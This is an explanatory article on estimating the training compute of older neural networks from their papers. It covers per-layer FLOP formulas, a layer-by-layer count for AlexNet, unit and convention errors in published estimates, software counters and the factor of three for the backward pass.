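# Reconstructing the training compute of older AI models from published papers

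## What training compute is and why it has to be reconstructed

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. It is one of the usual measures of a model's scale, alongside the number of adjustable weights and the amount of training data. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM* by researchers at Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI development, gives figures ranging from about 7 × 10^5 operations for Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1958, an early learning machine, up to 3 × 10^25 for OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate based on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. Most AI papers don't give a total, so anyone who wants one has to work it out from whatever the paper does contain.

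### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training is a search for weights that bring the formula's output close to the right answers. Take a very small network with two inputs, two intermediate units and one output. Each unit multiplies every number that comes into it by a weight and adds up the products. That makes six weights, four leading into the intermediate units and two into the output. (Real networks also put each sum through a simple non-linear function, which costs little.)

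Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1 and the right answer is 3. One intermediate unit has weights 0.5 and 1, so it computes 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. The other has weights 1 and −1, so it computes 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1. The output unit has weights 1 and 0.5, so it computes 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. This is the forward pass, and its result is 0.5 too low.

The backward pass uses that error to calculate how each weight should change. Each output weight should change in proportion to the error times the number that the weight multiplied, which is 0.5 × 2 = 1 for one and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the other. Multiplying the error by the output weights gives the errors for the two intermediate units, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same rule then gives changes of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 for the four weights leading into those units. The update changes every weight by a small fraction of these amounts, say a hundredth,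 which raises the network's output on the same example from 2.5 to about 2.56.

In practice the computer averages the changes over a batch of examples before it updates the weights. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 10, an epoch contains 100 updates, and 20 epochs contain 2,000.

The forward pass takes six multiplications, each followed by an addition to a running sum, which makes 12 operations. The backward pass usually takes about twice as many, because for each weight it both passes the error further back and calculates the weight's own change. The toy network skips some of this work because it has no earlier layer to pass the error to, but the rule of thumb ignores that. The total is therefore 12 + 24 = 36 operations per example. Twenty epochs of 1,000 examples take 36 × 20,000 = 720,000 operations, about as many as the Perceptron's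 entire training. Updating the weights adds a few operations per weight per batch, which estimators generally leave out.

### Units

An addition or multiplication of this kind is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, after the format in which computers usually store fractional numbers. FLOP is a count of operations, while FLOP/s is a machine's speed in operations per second. The two are easy to confuse in print. In the worked examples for *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, "TFLOPS" is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, but "0.75 GFLOPS" is a count of multiply-adds for the image network AlexNet. Each multiply-add is two operations, so the next step in the calculation doubles that count.

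A multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for the group's database of models, counts it as two FLOP, to match how chip makers usually state speeds. Some papers and software tools count it as one, so a reader who misses the difference will be off by a factor of two. For early machines that worked in whole numbers, Epoch AI counts integer operations instead of floating-point ones. It also counts 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally, which matters for old systems too.

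OpenAI stated its results in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs when it runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day, which is 10^15 × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. One of OpenAI's figures for AlexNet, 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, converts to 0.0058 × 8.64 × 10^19, or about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. *Please Report Your Compute* rounds the unit to 10^20 FLOP, which is 16% too high but accurate enough for order-of-magnitude estimates.

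### Two routes to the total

*AI and Compute* set out two ways of estimating the total, and later estimators have largely followed them. The operation-counting route starts from the model and its data:

training compute = operations per example × examples processed

The hardware route starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the highest FLOP/s that the chip's maker states for a given number format, and utilization is the fraction of that speed the training run achieved. The toy network example above used operation counting. The two methods need different facts, so a paper may have enough information for one but not the other. If it has enough for both, the two estimates can be checked against each other. OpenAI and Epoch AI both prefer to count operations when a paper allows it. The hardware method nearly always requires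 assuming a utilization.

### Which operations belong to the run

Teams seldom train a network just once. They try different numbers of layers, learning rates and other settings (hyperparameters) and publish the version that worked. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) recorded only the final training run, mostly out of necessity. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), researchers generally do not mention the compute used for runs that did not feed directly into the final model. *Please Report Your Compute* also recommends counting only the final run, though it acknowledges that including the experiments would be more rigorous.

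Many models go through a long pretraining phase on general data, then a shorter fine-tuning phase on a particular task. Epoch AI includes pretraining in a model's total training compute, along with the training of any pretrained model used as a component, and records fine-tuning in a separate column. So if a university group spends a week adapting somebody else's large network, the total for the adapted model includes the compute used to train the original network.

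Much of the compute used to develop a model falls outside its final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs of released models at 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research-and-development compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. These are shares of spending, and the share of operations is probably somewhat higher because experiments tend to leave chips idle for longer. The remaining spending also covers basic research and models that were never released. For a single model, Granite 3 8B, IBM put the cost at about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run and another $2 million for hyperparameter searches, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency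 Index*. Older papers seldom include such breakdowns, so it is hard to know whether the share outside the final run has grown or shrunk over the decades. The trend in final-run compute may therefore differ from the trend in the total compute used to develop models.

What counts as training compute is less clear when the search is itself the method. Neural Architecture Search trains thousands of candidate networks to find a good design. OpenAI counted all 12,800 candidates and arrived at 22 petaflop/s-days. One candidate alone would come to about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days.

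### Why anyone wants the figure

Amodei and Hernandez named three drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, more data and more compute. They argued that the first two are hard to track, while compute is unusually easy to quantify. A list of models with their dates and training compute shows how fast developers have scaled up and how that pace compares with improvements in computer hardware.

The same list helps to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Suppose an image classifier from 2012 and another from 2020 reach the same score on the same test, but the later one needed a tenth of the training compute. By this measure, methods became ten times more efficient over those eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu studied image classifiers with a dataset of compute estimates in 2022, and *Please Report Your Compute* cites their work as a reason to publish training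 compute. A bad estimate for an old model does more direct harm here than in the list's other uses. If the 2012 classifier used only half the estimated compute, the efficiency gain was fivefold.

Other readers want to know what it would take to repeat an experiment, or want to forecast what larger models will be able to do. Regulators also care, because some regulatory frameworks use a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

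### How the practice grew

*AI and Compute* covered 15 systems from 2012 to 2018. Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose papers gave enough information for an estimate. In most cases they confirmed the details with the original authors. They found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months. In 2019 Sastry and colleagues added an addendum with 10 papers from before 2012, going back to the perceptron, and found a doubling time of about two years between 1959 and 2012. Many of the papers omitted details of the computers, so where possible the team programmed the old models and used software to count the operations.

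Because the 2018 list had so few systems, adding a handful could change the apparent trend. Sevilla and colleagues recount that Lyzhov added seven newer models in 2021 and concluded that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Sevilla and colleagues' own dataset had 123 systems from 1952 onward. In it, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after that. For a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, it doubled about every ten months. They included the reasoning behind each estimate in the dataset so that others could check it, and warned that the collection was biased in several ways and probably contained mistakes.

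That dataset became Epoch AI's database, which launched on the group's public data page in June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. Epoch AI counted over 800 notable models at the time. The database now lists more than 3,500 models from 1950 to the present, including some that aren't classed as notable. Not every entry has a compute estimate, because there is often too little public information.

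### Why authors leave it out

The 2023 appeal opened with the finding that none of the papers that won awards or honorable mentions at three major AI conferences in 2021 (ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS) stated its compute explicitly, for example as a number of FLOP. The Epoch AI researchers were fairly forgiving, because the field had no norm for reporting the number and few standard tools for measuring it. They had also found that profilers, programs that measure other programs as they run, sometimes overcount and sometimes undercount. NeurIPS encouraged authors to report compute, but in practice a description of the hardware and training set-up was typically enough. The researchers did not accept this as a substitute and asked for the number of FLOP, together with the number format.

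Later evidence suggests that the norm has not been widely adopted. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, used a language model to search some 6,500 papers from 2022 to 2024 for details of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most networks train. The model found the number of GPUs in 16.5% of the papers and the type in 24.2%. Those shares are probably too low, because in a sample of 312 papers, human readers found a GPU count in 172 and the model found one in only 116. Even after correcting for this, most papers would still lack a GPU count.

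Published GPU counts are not always right. Hao and colleagues compared the published count with the first author's own account for 140 papers, and in 65 cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated. Some respondents said they had run experiments on several set-ups and reported only the one used for the most experiments. A GPU count is also of little use for the hardware route without a duration. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found in a manual audit that only 92 of 240 language-processing papers that reported GPUs gave any indication of how much computing was used, and the indications were too varied to compare.

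Conference checklists help only partly, because authors can decline to give the details. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) answers "No" to the checklist question on whether it reports the hardware type, memory and running time for each experiment, on the grounds that everything was small and ran on a single processor in minutes to hours. That is reasonable for this paper, but the same reasoning can leave a small model that later turns out to matter without a compute figure.

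Wan and colleagues scored 13 AI companies in 2025 and found that only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute of their flagship model's final training run. AI21 Labs had reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP the year before but gave no figure in 2025. Wan and colleagues suspect that companies now withhold the figure because they see compute as a competitive advantage, and they found companies most secretive about the models that probably used the most. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that developers released 80 of 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, so readers can't use the code to work out the compute either. Older papers are often easier to work from. They may leave out the chips and the hours, but many describe the network closely enough that a reader can count its operations.

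## Counting the operations in one forward pass

The operation-counting method starts with the number of operations in one forward pass. The formula varies by layer type, but it is always the number of multiply-adds, doubled to get FLOP.

### Formulas for the common layers

A fully connected layer with N inputs and M outputs has N × M weights, one for each pair of input and output. Each weight is used in one multiply-add per example, so the layer needs 2NM FLOP. For the toy network's two layers, this gives 2 × 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 × 1 = 12, the same as before. Biases (constants that real layers add to each sum) and the non-linear function take roughly 2M more operations. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 1,000 outputs, they add 2,000 operations to 8.2 million, and estimators ignore them.

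On a chip, a fully connected layer is a matrix multiplication. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2mnk FLOP. Some people write mnk instead, and according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, an online guide to compute accounting, this is the most common reason that papers' FLOP counts differ by a factor of two.

A convolutional layer works on a grid of H × W positions with C numbers (channels) at each position. For a colour photograph, C is 3. The layer has D filters, each a block of K × K × C weights. A filter slides across the grid, and at every stop the layer multiplies the patch underneath by the filter's weights and adds up the products to get one output number. Each output number therefore takes K²C multiply-adds. There are D of them at every stop, so the layer needs

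FLOP = 2 × K² × C × D × H′ × W′

where H′ and W′ are the height and width of the output grid. They depend on the stride S, which is how far the filter moves each time, and the padding P, which is how many rows of zeros the network adds at each edge:

H′ = (H − K + 2P) / S + 1, rounded down

The width is calculated the same way. When the padding roughly offsets the filter size, H′ is close to H/S, and the operation count simplifies to about 2K²CHWD/S².

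OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, counts the operations in DQN, a DeepMind network that learned to play Atari games. It treats the input as 84 × 84 with three channels. The first layer has 16 filters of 8 × 8 with a stride of 4, so the output grid is (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions wide, and the layer needs 20 × 20 × 3 × 16 × 8 × 8 = 1.23 million multiply-adds. The next layer has 32 filters of 4 × 4 with a stride of 2 and needs 0.66 million. A fully connected layer from 9 × 9 × 32 values to 256 units needs another 0.66 million, for a total of about 2.55 million. The short formula would have made the first grid 21 positions wide and overcounted that layer's operations by about 10%. Using three input channels causes a larger error. DQN read a stack of four greyscale frames, so C should be 4, which raises the total to 2.97 million.

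Recurrent layers process a sequence one step at a time and take their own output as an extra input at the next step. With N new inputs and M outputs, a plain recurrent layer is a fully connected layer with N + M inputs, so each step takes 2(N + M)M FLOP. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard layer for text and speech before 2017, does this calculation four times per step, which takes 8(N + M)M FLOP. Three of the results are gates that control what the layer discards, stores and outputs, and the fourth is the candidate for new memory. The GRU, a simplified version, does the calculation three times, which takes 6(N + M)M FLOP. These counts are per step, so a sequence of 20 words takes 20 times as many FLOP.

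Attention layers, the core of today's language models, compare each token (a word or part of a word) with the other tokens in the sequence. Suppose that W numbers represent each token. The layer multiplies them by three weight matrices to get a query and a key of D numbers each and a value of N numbers, which takes 2W(2D + N) FLOP. It then multiplies the token's query by the keys of all L tokens in the sequence, for 2LD FLOP, and uses the results to take a weighted sum of the L values, for 2LN. The total per token is

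FLOP = 2W(2D + N) + 2L(D + N)

Most models run several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. With H heads, the operation count is H times as large, plus 2HNM for a final matrix that combines the results into M numbers.

The term with L in it is the one that people tend to forget, because it grows with the length of the text and not with the number of weights. Take 16 heads, W and M of 1,024, and D and N of 64. The weight matrices cost 8.4 million FLOP per token at any length, and the comparisons cost 4,096 FLOP for each token in the sequence. With 20 tokens the comparisons add 1%. With 2,048 tokens they double the cost of the layer. (A model that lets each token look only at earlier ones needs about half as many comparisons, which the formula ignores.)

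### Connections and parameters

Two well-known shortcuts estimate the number of operations in a forward pass without going through the network layer by layer. One doubles the number of parameters (weights and biases), and the other doubles the number of connections. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide with formulas for each layer type, calls the second more precise.

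A connection is a link between two units along which the network multiplies a value by a weight. Each connection is one multiply-add, so counting connections works for nearly any layer. The parameter rule works only if the network uses each weight exactly once per example, as it does in fully connected layers. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at each of its H′ × W′ output positions, so it has H′ × W′ times as many connections as weights. An LSTM uses its weights once per step, so the parameter rule works for a single word but not for a whole sentence.

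Embedding tables, by contrast, make an estimate based on parameter count too high. Language models use these tables to turn each token into a list of numbers. With a vocabulary of 30,000 and 1,024 numbers per token, the table holds 31 million parameters, but the model only looks up one row per token, which takes no arithmetic. The final layer of the same model may well have a matrix of the same size that scores every word in the vocabulary, which takes 61 million FLOP per token. An estimator therefore needs to know how many of the vocabulary parameters are at each end of the network.

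In attention, the products of queries and keys involve no stored weights, so the connection rule works only if each product counts as a connection. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, Epoch AI counts only the connections in the active parts.

For image networks, the parameter rule isn't even reliable for ranking models by operation count. *Hardware for Machine Learning* (2016) lists the weights and multiply-adds for several well-known networks. AlexNet has 61 million weights and 724 million multiply-adds, about 12 per weight. ResNet-50 (2015) has 25.5 million weights and 3.9 billion multiply-adds, about 150 per weight. AlexNet therefore needs less than a fifth as many operations as ResNet-50, despite having more than twice as many parameters.

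### AlexNet, layer by layer

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. AlexNet has five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, and the paper gives its parameter count as 60 million.

Its convolutions also follow two parallel paths, which changes the count by more than half. *Resource-Efficient Neural Networks for Embedded Systems* (2020) explains that the network was too large for one graphics card of the time, so it ran on two. Each card held half the filters. In layers 2, 4 and 5, each filter took input only from the channels on its own card, so it was half as deep as it would otherwise have been. Layer 3 and the fully connected layers took input from both cards.

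| Layer | Weights per output value | Output values | Multiply-adds with the split (millions) | Without the split (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 105.4 | 105.4 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5 × 48 (96 without the split) | 27 × 27 × 256 | 223.9 | 447.9 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 149.5 | 149.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3 × 192 (384) | 13 × 13 × 384 | 112.1 | 224.3 |
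| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3 × 192 (384) | 13 × 13 × 256 | 74.8 | 149.5 |
| Fully connected 1 | 6 × 6 × 256 | 4,096 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Total | | | 724.4 | 1,135.3 |

Pooling layers follow convolutions 1, 2 and 5. They keep only the largest value in each small patch, which shrinks the grid from 55 to 27, then to 13, then to 6. Pooling and normalization add few operations. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) puts the normalization after the first convolution at 12 million FLOP, under 1% of the total.

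With the split, one forward pass takes 0.724 billion multiply-adds, or 1.45 billion FLOP. *Hardware for Machine Learning* gives matching figures of 666 million multiply-adds for the convolutions and 58.6 million for the fully connected layers. The table also shows that the convolutions hold only 2.3 million of the 61 million weights but account for 92% of the multiply-adds. The parameter rule, which counts two FLOP per parameter, therefore gives 0.12 billion FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 12.

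The parameter count is still useful for checking the layer sizes. The split network has 60,965,224 weights and biases, exactly the number that *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* gives for a trained copy of AlexNet. Without the split, it would have about 62.4 million. The rounded figure of 60 million is hardly precise enough to show whether the network was split, since the split removes only 2% of the parameters, though it removes 36% of the multiply-adds.

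### Why published AlexNet counts differ

OpenAI's 2018 analysis used 0.75 billion multiply-adds per forward pass, but its printed total for the whole run fits 0.725 billion better, so 0.75 is probably that count rounded. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used 0.77 billion, a count from a program that tallies operations automatically.

That program counted operations for a slightly different network. Hernandez and Brown used the models that come with PyTorch, a programming library, and PyTorch's AlexNet has no split but has fewer filters in some layers (64 instead of 96 in the first, for instance). These two differences nearly cancel out, so its layers come to 0.714 billion multiply-adds, close to the count for the original network. The remaining 0.06 billion in the program's count may come from the fully connected layers, which contain 0.059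 billion multiply-adds, if the program counted two operations per multiply-add there and one in the convolutions. Either way, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.77 are within 7% of each other, a difference too small to matter for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The count in *On-Chip Optical Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bagherian, Skirlo and colleagues, 2018) is much further off. The paper compares a design for a light-based chip with ordinary electronics and gives 2,549,433,408 FLOP for one pass through AlexNet. At two FLOP per multiply-add, that is 1.27 billion multiply-adds, 76% above the count with the split.

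Most of the excess, 411 million multiply-adds, comes from leaving out the split. The other 139 million come from the first fully connected layer. Bagherian and colleagues fed it the 13 × 13 × 256 grid from the last convolution, but AlexNet first pools that grid down to 6 × 6 × 256. With the pooling restored, their count falls to 2.27 billion FLOP, which is right for a network without the split. Checking the parameter count would have exposed the pooling mistake, because a layer from 13 × 13 × 256 inputs to 4,096 units has 177 million weights, three times as many as the entire network.

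*Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* and Bagherian and colleagues' paper on optical chips both give a count of 448 million for the second convolution. The first source counts FLOP with the split, while Bagherian and colleagues count multiply-adds without it and then double the result. The two figures match only because removing the split doubles the count and treating each multiply-add as one operation instead of two halves it. In FLOP, Bagherian and colleagues' count for this layer is twice as high.

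### A formula that treats a convolution as fully connected

Epoch AI's guide includes an invented example in which the error is much larger. The network takes sequences averaging 20 images, each 400 × 400 with five channels. Each image passes through a convolutional layer with 16 filters of 5 × 5, a stride of 2 and padding of 2. An LSTM with 256 outputs then processes the results in order, and a small fully connected layer produces the final output.

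For the convolution, the guide uses 2H²W²CD/S², which gives 2 × 400² × 400² × 5 × 16 / 2² = 1.02 × 10^12 FLOP per image. The correct formula, 2K²CHWD/S², gives 2 × 5² × 5 × 400 × 400 × 16 / 2² = 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP. The guide's result is 6,400 times too high because its formula uses the area of the image (160,000) instead of the area of the filter (25).

The formula's result of 1.02 × 10^12 FLOP is the same as the count for a fully connected layer with 800,000 input values per image and 640,000 output values (2 × 800,000 × 640,000). The formula therefore counts every output as connected to the whole image, when each is connected only to a small patch. Under the connection rule, 16 filters with 125 weights each, applied at 200 × 200 positions, make 80 million connections, and doubling that gives the correct count of 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP.

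The mistake affects the rest of the example. The LSTM takes 8 × (640,000 + 256) × 256 = 1.31 × 10^9 FLOP per image. This looks negligible next to the mistaken figure of 10^12 for the convolution, so the guide drops it. The guide then multiplies the convolution alone by the number of images and by three for the forward and backward passes, which gives 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP for the training run. With the right formula, the LSTM takes eight times as much compute as the convolution, and the two together take 1.47 × 10^9 FLOP per image and about 1.1 × 10^16 for the run. The published total is about 700 times too high.

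Epoch AI had not fully corrected this error by 2026. In January, the guide's table of layers had the right formula for convolutions, but the worked example still had the wrong one and both wrong results. In May, the methods page for Epoch AI's database still had the wrong formula, 2H²W²CD/S², in its table. This is worse, since readers are more likely to copy a formula from a table than from an example. The formula would overcount the operations in AlexNet's first layer more than 400-fold.

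Both pages have another error in the formula for transposed convolutions, which networks use to enlarge an image. They give 2DHWC²K², which squares C, the number of input channels. The layer has D × K² × C weights and uses each one at H × W positions, so C should not be squared. With 256 input channels, the printed formula gives a count 256 times too high.

### The units in Hernandez and Brown's table

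A published compute figure can be misleading even when the layers are counted correctly. To measure how much less compute it took to match AlexNet as methods improved, Hernandez and Brown trained later image networks until each reached AlexNet's accuracy, and listed the compute for each one. Their best-known result is that EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet.

In their list, AlexNet has 266.1 "teraflop/s-days". One teraflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^16 FLOP, so this would be 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about 50 times OpenAI's figure from two years earlier. The inputs stand in the same row: 90 epochs, 0.77 billion operations per image and 1.28 million images per epoch. Their product is 8.87 × 10^16. The formula under the table stops there, but the published figure also includes a factor of three for the forward and backward passes:

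90 × 0.77 × 10^9 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 3 = 2.661 × 10^17

That is 266.1 in units of 10^15 operations. Hernandez and Brown evidently left out the last step, dividing by the number of operations in a teraflop/s-day, which gives 3.1. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a web page where the company planned to track further progress, confirms this by listing AlexNet at 3.1 teraflop/s-days and EfficientNet at 0.069, where the paper has 6.0.

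The figure of 3.1 teraflop/s-days is still only half of the usual count, because the calculation treats each multiply-add as one operation. The paper's column heading is "gigaflops/img", but the 0.77 billion it lists are multiply-adds. Counting each as two operations gives 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP, or 6.2 teraflop/s-days. This is close to the 5.4 that OpenAI got in 2018 by counting AlexNet's operations. The remaining difference comes from using 0.77 billion multiply-adds instead of 0.725 billion, and 1.28 million images instead of 1.2 million.

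The 44-fold gain holds even if every row is 86.4 times too high because of the unit, or half what it should be because each multiply-add was counted as one operation. Either factor applies to both numbers in the ratio and cancels, so 266.1 / 6.0, 3.1 / 0.069 and 6.2 / 0.139 all come to about 44.

The ratio depends on every row following the same convention, but Hernandez and Brown took AlexNet's operations from the counting program and EfficientNet's, 0.39 billion per image, from the EfficientNet paper. That figure is close to the 0.41 billion multiply-adds that a different counting program, *flops-counter.pytorch* (2018), gives for the same network, so the paper also counts a multiply-add as one operation. If it had counted two, its figure would have been about 0.78 billion, and the gain would have been 22.

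Readers can easily mix the conventions. Comparing AlexNet's 5.4 teraflop/s-days from the 2018 analysis with EfficientNet's 0.069 from the 2020 web page gives a 78-fold gain. A reader who trusts the label in the paper and uses 6.0 for EfficientNet will find no gain. The web page also has both conventions under one column heading. It lists the translation system Seq2Seq at 465 teraflop/s-days, counting a multiply-add as two operations, so Seq2Seq seems to have needed 150 times as much compute as AlexNet. On a common convention, it needed about 75 times as much.

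An error in one network's operation count can distort a ratio even when both counts follow the same convention. Hernandez and Brown list 2.00 billion operations per image for GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014, and conclude that it was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet. *Hardware for Machine Learning* lists 1.43 billion multiply-adds for GoogLeNet, and flops-counter.pytorch lists 1.51 billion. With flops-counter.pytorch's figures for both networks and the same numbers of epochs, the gain would be about 5.4 times.

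### Counting with software

When code for a network exists, people usually count with a program that runs one example through the network, records the size of every layer and applies the formulas. This prevents several of the mistakes above, such as skipping a pooling layer or using the image's area in place of the filter's, because the program uses the actual size of each grid and filter.

For a forward pass, these programs are reliable. In *How to measure FLOP for Neural Networks empirically?*, an article for Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn compared several of them on 13 image networks, including AlexNet. Three programs that work from the layers (fvcore, ptflops and pthflops) count a multiply-add as one operation, while PyTorch's built-in profiler counts it as two. After he adjusted for this difference, all four gave nearly the same results.

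Hobbhahn had more trouble with an NVIDIA profiler that monitors the graphics card during the run. It missed some operations and counted others repeatedly, including one in the forward pass of VGG-13 that it counted 16 times. Its count per image also changed with the batch size, which should make no difference. He wanted this profiler mainly because the layer-based programs can't measure the backward pass, so it isn't needed to estimate the forward pass alone.

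The labels on these counts are a bigger problem than their accuracy. The first release of *pytorch-OpCounter*, the program that Hernandez and Brown later used, listed AlexNet at 0.71 under the heading "FLOPs(G)", although 0.71 billion is the number of multiply-adds. Hernandez and Brown's label "gigaflops/img" may well come from that heading. Another program, *calflops*, avoids the ambiguity by returning FLOP and multiply-adds as separate numbers.

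Some programs mix conventions. The documentation for *FLOPs Tool* gives two operations per multiply-add in a convolution but only one in a fully connected layer. The lower count for fully connected layers reduces the total by just 4% on AlexNet, where convolutions account for nearly all the operations, but it would halve the total on a network made up only of fully connected layers. The usual correction for a program that counts multiply-adds is to double its output, but here that would correct the count for fully connected layers and make the count for convolutions twice as high as it should be.

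Epoch AI warns that some programs also ignore operations they have no rule for, which matters most for old or unusual designs. Totals also differ slightly depending on whether a program includes biases, pooling and the like. Flops-counter.pytorch itself gives either 0.72 or 0.71 billion for AlexNet, depending on which of its two methods the user picks.

A counter measures only the code it is run on, and a rewritten model may differ from the original. PyTorch's AlexNet has nearly as many parameters as the original (61.10 million against 60.97 million), but its layers are not the same. The count also depends on the input size. Doubling the height and width of the image roughly quadruples the operations in the convolutional layers without adding any weights to them. Before running a counter on a rewritten model, it is therefore worth checking the model's filter sizes, number of channels and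 input size against the original paper. Trying the counter on one small convolution and one small fully connected layer will also show which counting convention it follows for each.

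## From one forward pass to a whole training run

To get from one forward pass to a whole training run, an estimator multiplies by a factor that adds the backward pass and then by the number of examples the network processed:

training compute = forward-pass FLOP × 3 × examples processed

Published estimates have gone wrong on both the factor of three and the number of examples.

### Why the factor is three

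A fully connected layer with n weights needs 2n FLOP per example in the forward pass. The backward pass makes the same two calculations as in the toy network. Finding the change for each weight takes n multiplications, plus n additions to update the batch's running totals. Finding the errors to pass to the previous layer takes another 2n FLOP. The backward pass therefore takes 4n FLOP, and the two passes together take 6n. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth observation data, derives the factor in the same way. A convolution uses each weight many times, but every use needs the same two calculations in the backward pass, so the ratio of backward to forward FLOP is still 2:1.

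*ELECTRA* (2020), a paper on a language model of that name, assumes that the backward pass takes as much compute as the forward pass, on the grounds that matrix multiplications take the same compute in both directions. Each multiplication does, but the backward pass has two for every one in the forward pass. The paper's totals are therefore about two-thirds of what the usual factor would give. For example, its 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP for the language model BERT-Base would become 9.6 × 10^19.

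To include the backward pass, Epoch AI's guide multiplies forward-pass compute by 3 in its main text but by 3.5 in its appendix on recurrent networks. The 3.5 probably comes from an older estimate, still in another appendix, that the backward pass takes 5 FLOP per parameter, or 2.5 times the forward pass. The backward pass's two matrix products account for only 4 of those 5 FLOP, so the recurrent formula gives a total that is 17% too high.

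That other appendix is about dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. The operation count needs no adjustment for dropout, because the usual code multiplies the switched-off units by zero and still does the full calculation.

### When the ratio isn't 2:1

Hobbhahn and Sevilla (2021), writing for Epoch AI, found that the ratio of backward to forward operations can range from 1:1 to 3:1. The first layer has no earlier layer to pass errors to, so it skips one of the backward pass's two matrix products and its ratio is 1:1. The weight update raises the ratio. The simplest update rule multiplies each weight's gradient by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight, which takes 2 FLOP per weight. In a fully connected layer, that equals the forward pass for one example. The update happens once per batch, so it raises the ratio noticeably only when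 batches are tiny.

| Where most of the operations are | Large batches, or convolutions | Tiny batches, fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| Later layers | 2:1 | 3:1 |

Hobbhahn and Sevilla checked this on small networks. As batch size grew, the ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute approached 1:1 in a network with 150,528 inputs and nearly all its weights in the first layer, and fell from about 3:1 to 2:1 in a network with a single input. Batch size had no visible effect on the ratio in a small convolutional network. The derivation is better evidence than these measurements, because the NVIDIA profiler they used miscounts some operations and they corrected its output by hand.

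More elaborate update rules take more compute. Hobbhahn and Sevilla count about 18 FLOP per weight for Adam, a popular one. With Adam, the backward-to-forward compute ratio in the later layers of a fully connected network is 2 + 9/B for a batch of B examples, or 11:1 for a single example and 2.04:1 for a batch of 256.

The first-layer exception matters more for old networks, which had few layers. AlexNet's first convolution accounts for 105 million of the network's 724 million multiply-adds, so the correct factor is about 2.85, and the usual factor of 3 overstates the total by 5%. In ResNet-152, a 152-layer image network, the first layer accounts for about 1% of the operations.

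### Operations repeated to save memory

The weight changes depend on the numbers that entered each layer in the forward pass, so the computer normally keeps those numbers (the activations) until the backward pass needs them. In a deep network, they can fill the chip's memory. In *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016), Chen, Xu and colleagues proposed keeping only a few. Their method divides a network of n layers into roughly √n segments and stores only each segment's output. When the backward pass reaches a segment, the computer runs that segment forward again to recover its other activations. This cut the memory for a 1,000-layer network from 48 to 7 gigabytes but added one forward pass per batch.

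With recomputation, the chips do the work of four forward passes instead of three, a third more than the model requires. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) includes the extra pass in its formula for training operations. Using that formula for a model trained without recomputation will overstate its compute by about a third.

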